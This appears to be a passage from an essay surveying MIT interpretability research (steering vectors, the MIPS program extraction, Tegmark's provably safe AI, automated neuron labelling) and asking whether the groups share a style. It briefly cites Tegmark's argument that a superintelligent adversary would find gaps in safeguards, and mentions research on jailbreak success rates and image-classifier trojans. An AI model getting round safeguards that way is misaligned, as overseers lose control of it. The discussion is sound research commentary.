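A follow-up from MIT shows that such methods can be fragile. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used the same 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. Every prompt ends with the same few formatting tokens, and researchers have to choose which token's activation to learn from. The table shows the percentage of concepts that could be steered with RFM vectors.

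| Concepts | Marker that opens the assistant's header | Marker that closes it (the earlier choice) | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 10.3 | 72.7 |
| Places | 76.7 | 20.0 | 77.9 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 54.7 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Average | 61.3 | 49.3 | 78.2 |

Moving the measurement by two tokens makes most fears steerable. A researcher who tried only the closing marker might have concluded that Llama doesn't represent fears as directions, even though the method caused the failure. MIT News wrote that the team had "proved" it could steer more than 500 concepts, but on this model the original choice of token worked for only about half of them.

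Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the token automatically by using the instructions in their training prompts. A prompt with the concept begins with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and a prompt without it has none. At each layer, they select the token that attends most to the instruction. They also replace the label 1 with the amount of attention, since an instruction may affect some prompts more than others, and they steer only the layers where this attention is significantly high. With all three changes, they steered about 95% of the concepts.

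But if the training prompts already instruct the model to act afraid of marriage, the obvious baseline is that instruction alone. The early paper's steering comparison includes five kinds of vector but not a plain instruction. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an experiment in steering with SAE features, the best steering method did worse than a simple instruction in the system prompt. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that steering can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. Vectors do offer finer control in some cases. Beaglehole and colleagues learned one from product reviews with one to five stars, and by changing its strength they could gradually move a model's average rating from bad to good. For an ordinary persona, though, researchers need to show that a vector adds something beyond the instruction used to create it.

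### From a network to a Python program

Tegmark's group has also tried to replace networks with readable programs. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built MIPS, a fully automatic system that trains a small network on a task and then converts it into Python. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state $\mathbf{h}$:

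$$\mathbf{h}_i=f(\mathbf{h}_{i-1},\mathbf{x}_i), \qquad \mathbf{y}_i=g(\mathbf{h}_i).$$

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right. It then simplifies the network without changing what it computes and checks whether its internal states fall into a limited set of clusters. If they do, tables can describe the whole network, and MIPS looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce those tables.

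The clusters often represent whole numbers in disguise. If the states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can read them as $1.5k+0.2$ with $k=1,2,4,5$. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. The core of the program MIPS extracted is

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

`c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers, `b` is the carried digit and `a` is the output. The symbol `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Adding 1 and 1 with nothing carried therefore outputs 0 and carries 1. This is the usual method of adding in columns, which the network learned from examples alone.

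MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, from which simple arithmetic gives the overlap.

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved it | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS solved it | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS failed | 11 | 19 |

In the MIT thesis *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety*, which presents the same system, Lad (2024) says the system outperformed GPT-4 on those 13 tasks. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 Turbo saw a single pair of ten-item lists and had three attempts, while the networks trained on millions of examples. The researchers had also discarded any task the networks couldn't learn. They say the benchmark can't show that MIPS is better than a language model, only that it can solve some tasks that a language model fails. GPT-4 Turbo is also long out of date.

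MIPS failed on some networks because they used continuous quantities that don't form clusters, and on others because a little noise put a few wrong entries in the tables. It extracted a program that keeps a running sum modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, although the networks had learned all of these tasks perfectly. Michaud and colleagues left transformers to future work.

A correct program may not be readable. MIPS produced two programs for the same network, which sums the last five numbers in a list. Without its simplifying steps, MIPS produced five entangled updates with constants such as 190 and 480. With them, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

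### Mechanisms and vectors

Of these tools, only MIPS has to recover a mechanism. If it gets one step of the network's procedure wrong, the program it produces gives wrong answers. Recovering the mechanism also lets people prove things about the program. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language for checking programs mathematically, to prove that the extracted adder works for any binary numbers, including ones far longer than those tested. Tegmark wants this kind of guarantee for AI systems, though here it covers a tiny network and part of the proof needed work by hand.

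A concept vector gives no such guarantee. Researchers can steer a model towards a fear of marriage without knowing how it represents marriage or produces fearful sentences. General understanding did help to build the tool, however. MIT News says that RFMs rely on a mathematical mechanism by which neural networks learn features, and the improvement from 49% to 95% came from following attention, a known part of every transformer. But the researchers didn't need to explain the computation that produces any of the 512 concepts.

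The "living room" feature falls in between. Its label didn't make the probe more accurate, but it helped the researchers make a good guess about why the probe had failed, and they could check that guess by translating the phrase into 15 languages. MAIA's repair of the dog-breed classifier also relied on descriptions of what neurons respond to, without a full account of how the classifier works.

The most detailed mechanism the group has described in language models, the helix used for addition, hasn't yet led to a comparable tool. The helix account explains how models add, which they could already do. *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight* (Kantamneni, 2025) presents this account alongside the disappointing SAE results.

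## Is there a common MIT style?

Kantamneni's thesis includes both a study of the mechanism of addition and a practical test of sparse autoencoders. If one student's work can contain such different research, any style common to all of MIT must be fairly loose. To share a style, the groups would still have to choose similar problems and trust similar evidence. They would also have to do both noticeably more than researchers at other institutions, or the habits would belong to the whole field.

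Nobody appears to have claimed in print that MIT has a common style. The closest thing to such a claim is *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025), an essay that divides interpretability by discipline rather than by university. It compares mainstream research, which takes a model apart piece by piece, to a biologist mapping the pathways in a cell. It argues for a complementary approach from physics, which looks for principles that hold across many models. Tegmark's group does both kinds of work. Its effective theory of grokking ignores most of the network's parts, while its work on addition in GPT-J traces a sum through particular layers.

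### Twelve studies compared

In the table below, "known truth" means that the researchers could check their results against rules, algorithms or faults they knew in advance.

| Study | Group | Object studied | Method | Kind of evidence | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tegmark | Toy network learning addition | Effective theory | Known truth | Explain grokking and show that physics tools are useful |
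| Zhong and colleagues | Tegmark and Andreas | Transformers learning modular addition | Fitting formulas, isolating circles | Known truth, intervention | Find out whether networks rediscover familiar algorithms |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Tegmark | Llama-2 | Linear regression on activations | Probe, small interventions | Find out whether models learn more than superficial statistics |
| Li, Nye and Andreas | Andreas | BART and T5 | Reading and swapping activations | Known truth, probe, intervention | Test whether models trained on text represent situations |
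| Jin and Rinard | Rinard | Transformer that writes robot programs | Probes with changed word meanings | Known truth, probe | Find out whether models learn what programs do |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Torralba and Andreas | 2,000 artificial functions | Agents that choose inputs | Known truth | Compare methods of explanation |
| Rott Shaham and colleagues | Torralba and Andreas | Three vision models | Agent that runs experiments | Known truth (in part), practical test | Automate interpretability |
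| Casper and colleagues | Hadfield-Menell | Image classifier with trojans | Synthesizing triggers | Known truth, practical test | Test whether tools help people find faults |
| Huh and colleagues | Isola | Many vision and language models | Comparing nearest neighbours | Comparison between models | Argue that models are converging |
| Vafa and colleagues (2024) | Mullainathan and Rambachan | Transformers that give taxi directions | Comparing allowed routes | Known truth, probe, practical test | Test whether good predictors learn a coherent map |
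| Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues | Tegmark | Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B | Sparse autoencoder features | Probe, practical test | Test whether sparse autoencoders are useful |
| Beaglehole and colleagues | Radhakrishnan, with UC San Diego | Llama and other language models | Recursive feature machines | Probe, intervention, practical test | Monitor and steer models |

The most common shared feature is the use of cases where the answer is already known. It is central to seven of the studies, and MAIA's artificial neurons are an eighth example. Zhong and colleagues say mathematical tasks are useful benchmarks for interpretability because people understand the tasks themselves.

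The groups use the answers differently, though. Liu and colleagues derived a prediction from them, Jin and Rinard used them to label data for their probes, and Casper used them to score people's guesses.

The other kinds of evidence vary more from study to study. Six studies use probes, five include a practical test, and four intervene on a model's activations or embeddings. The study of converging models uses none of these. Studies also vary as much within Tegmark's group as between groups. His group's grokking theory and its test of sparse autoencoders have no kind of evidence in common, and the sparse autoencoder test is much closer to what Casper asks for.

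A dozen hand-picked studies can't show how common these habits are at MIT, but they make it hard to name a standard of evidence that all the groups accept.

### Who writes with whom

Joint papers are the best argument for a common style, because people who write together have to agree on what to study and what would count as a result. But some pairs write together much more often than others. MIT CSAIL's *Papers*, a list of about 80 papers by Andreas's group from 2019 to 2025, includes nine that Andreas wrote with Torralba and five with Kim, but only one with Tegmark and one with Hadfield-Menell. Eight are with the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. More than half of the papers with Torralba are about other subjects, such as robots and sperm whales.

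Within interpretability, Andreas and Torralba's team have worked together so closely that they barely count as separate groups. MIT CSAIL features five of the multimodal team's papers. Torralba is an author of all five, Andreas of four, and David Bau of Northeastern University of three. Similar habits in the two groups are therefore weak evidence of a style shared across MIT, and Bau's role suggests that the team's style is partly Northeastern's too.

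The Clock and Pizza paper is better evidence, because it brought together a physics group and a language group that rarely publish with each other, though it is only one paper about one task. The groups also shared some vocabulary: Zhong and colleagues call the switch between the two algorithms an "algorithmic phase transition", and for the term they cite an earlier study of in-context learning from Andreas's group. That study also used a small task with known answers, fitting linear models. A shared grant doesn't explain the partnership, because Tegmark and Ziming Liu had money from the Foundational Questions Institute, a family fund for cognitive science and the National Science Foundation's institute for AI and physics, while Andreas had a gift from Open Philanthropy.

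*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is better evidence of what the field agrees on than of anything particular to MIT. Its many contributors include Michaud and Tegmark from the physics group and Casper, one of the group's sharpest critics, but also researchers from Harvard, Northeastern, Goodfire and several other organizations.

### What the groups want

The groups' statements of purpose differ more than their methods do. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, calls for systems whose harmful use is impossible according to the laws of physics. He argues that persuading a judge that a system is safe wouldn't be enough, because a superintelligent adversary would find whatever the safeguards had missed. In another talk with the same title, he questions whether people should deploy powerful neural networks directly. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a way to fly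 a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, nobody would have him steer it. They would ask him to write the program and then verify it.

Understanding a network is therefore partly a step towards replacing it. The Tegmark AI Safety Group also tries to train networks that are easier to understand. In one project, the researchers gave each neuron a position in space and trained the network to prefer short connections. The resulting networks had few connections and separated into modules.

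Andreas wants his papers to change how people think. MIT Lingo describes a successful project as one whose influence outlasts the model it studied, and says it generally avoids problems with established leaderboards. Its members value knowledge of language as much as knowledge of machine learning, and are still interested in human language for its own sake. A good theory of how models represent speakers could satisfy Andreas even if, unlike Tegmark's proofs, it didn't guarantee anything about what a model will do.

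The multimodal team wants to build tools, and Rott Shaham told MIT CSAIL that the goal is an AI researcher that runs interpretability experiments by itself. Andreas co-authored the team's FIND benchmark, which scores competing methods. That fits a little awkwardly with his preference for insight over metrics, but he may work differently with different partners. FIND also isn't an established leaderboard, since nobody has competed on it yet.

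Hadfield-Menell's stated goal is the "safe, beneficial, and trustworthy deployment" of AI. Casper's *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* similarly judges interpretability by whether it helps align highly capable systems in practice. The Algorithmic Alignment Group's recent work also extends well beyond model internals. Its *Research* page lists 2025 papers on the abuse of deepfake video, the risks of models that anyone can download, and the unreliability of tests of models' cultural values.

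The purposes can overlap, since both Tegmark and Hadfield-Menell would welcome a proof about a deployed system. But a clear explanation of a circuit may be enough for Andreas, while Tegmark would still want a program to verify and Casper would ask which fault the explanation had helped someone find.

### The same habits elsewhere

The habits that recur at MIT are easy to find at other institutions. For example, researchers elsewhere also study tasks whose right answer can be worked out exactly. Researchers at Google DeepMind used modular addition; Kenneth Li, Viégas and Harvard's Wattenberg used Othello; and Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used line breaks.

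The MIT researchers don't present their approach as an MIT invention either. Zhong and colleagues cite ten works for the general aim of reverse-engineering networks, and only two are from Tegmark's group.

MIT's work on automated explanation has a close parallel at UC San Diego. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) presented a method for labelling neurons in vision models, in the same year as MILAN. It labelled every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. They checked its accuracy on neurons in the last layer, where the right description is known because each neuron corresponds to one of the classifier's categories. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), from San Diego and Texas, built a version that writes fuller descriptions and also tried it on models that predict land cover. Their method needs no training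 of its own, so researchers can swap in better general-purpose models as they appear, which is much the same advantage that Schwettmann claims for automation. A preference for automation, practical use and testing against known answers therefore isn't enough to identify a group as MIT's.

The use of physics also extends beyond MIT. *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability* describes work by Indranil Halder at Harvard on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. He used a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet, to derive how an attack's success rate grows with the number of answers the attacker samples. It also mentions Gaia Grosso, who has positions at both MIT and Harvard. *Introducing PIRAMID* presents a programme in which several research groups use statistical physics to study the randomness in trained networks. Tegmark's group has a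 recognizable style, with phase diagrams, conserved quantities and "quanta", but it shares much of this with other physicists and little of it with Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT.

### Students, computers and fashion

Some of the similarities within MIT arise simply because people carry methods with them when they change collaborators. Ziqian Zhong, co-first author of the Clock and Pizza paper, later wrote with Andreas about what transformers can do with random weights. Evan Hernandez worked on MILAN and MAIA with Torralba's team and on linear relations with Andreas and researchers elsewhere. These shared collaborators explain the overlap around Andreas quite well, but they explain less about Casper or Rinard, who reached known answers independently. Andreas also doesn't seem to want students to copy a house style, as his advising statement says they should explore widely and leave with their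 own research agenda.

Limited computing power could also push university groups towards small networks. Zhong and colleagues thank MIT SuperCloud, a shared computing service, and their transformers were tiny by commercial standards. But researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have far more computing power, also study small tasks. Computing limits probably affect which models MIT's researchers train more than their preference for problems with known answers. Their choice of existing language models also depends on access, because most of these methods require a model's activations.

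Trends in the field best explain the timing of this work. Studies of modular addition became more common after Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022. Two papers from Tegmark's group used Llama-2 within months of its release, and the group tested sparse autoencoders after Anthropic and others had made them popular. Researchers at many institutions took up the same topics and tools in the same order, so MIT's groups would look alike to some extent even if they had no contact with one another.

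The case for a distinct MIT style is weak. There is good evidence that many of these researchers like small problems with known answers, but no good evidence that they like them more than their peers do. The evidence is better for styles within individual groups, particularly Tegmark's group and the team around Torralba and Andreas, though even these styles owe a lot to people outside MIT.

A blind comparison could change that assessment. Researchers could pair each MIT paper with one from elsewhere on the same topic and from the same year, remove the names and affiliations, and ask experts to identify the MIT paper by its choice of problem and evidence. Random guesses would be right about half the time. If experts did much better across several MIT groups, and not just by recognizing papers by physicists, it would be reasonable to say that MIT has a common style. The comparison could also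 include papers by people who have left, such as Gurnee and Ziming Liu, to see whether any such style belongs to MIT or went with them.
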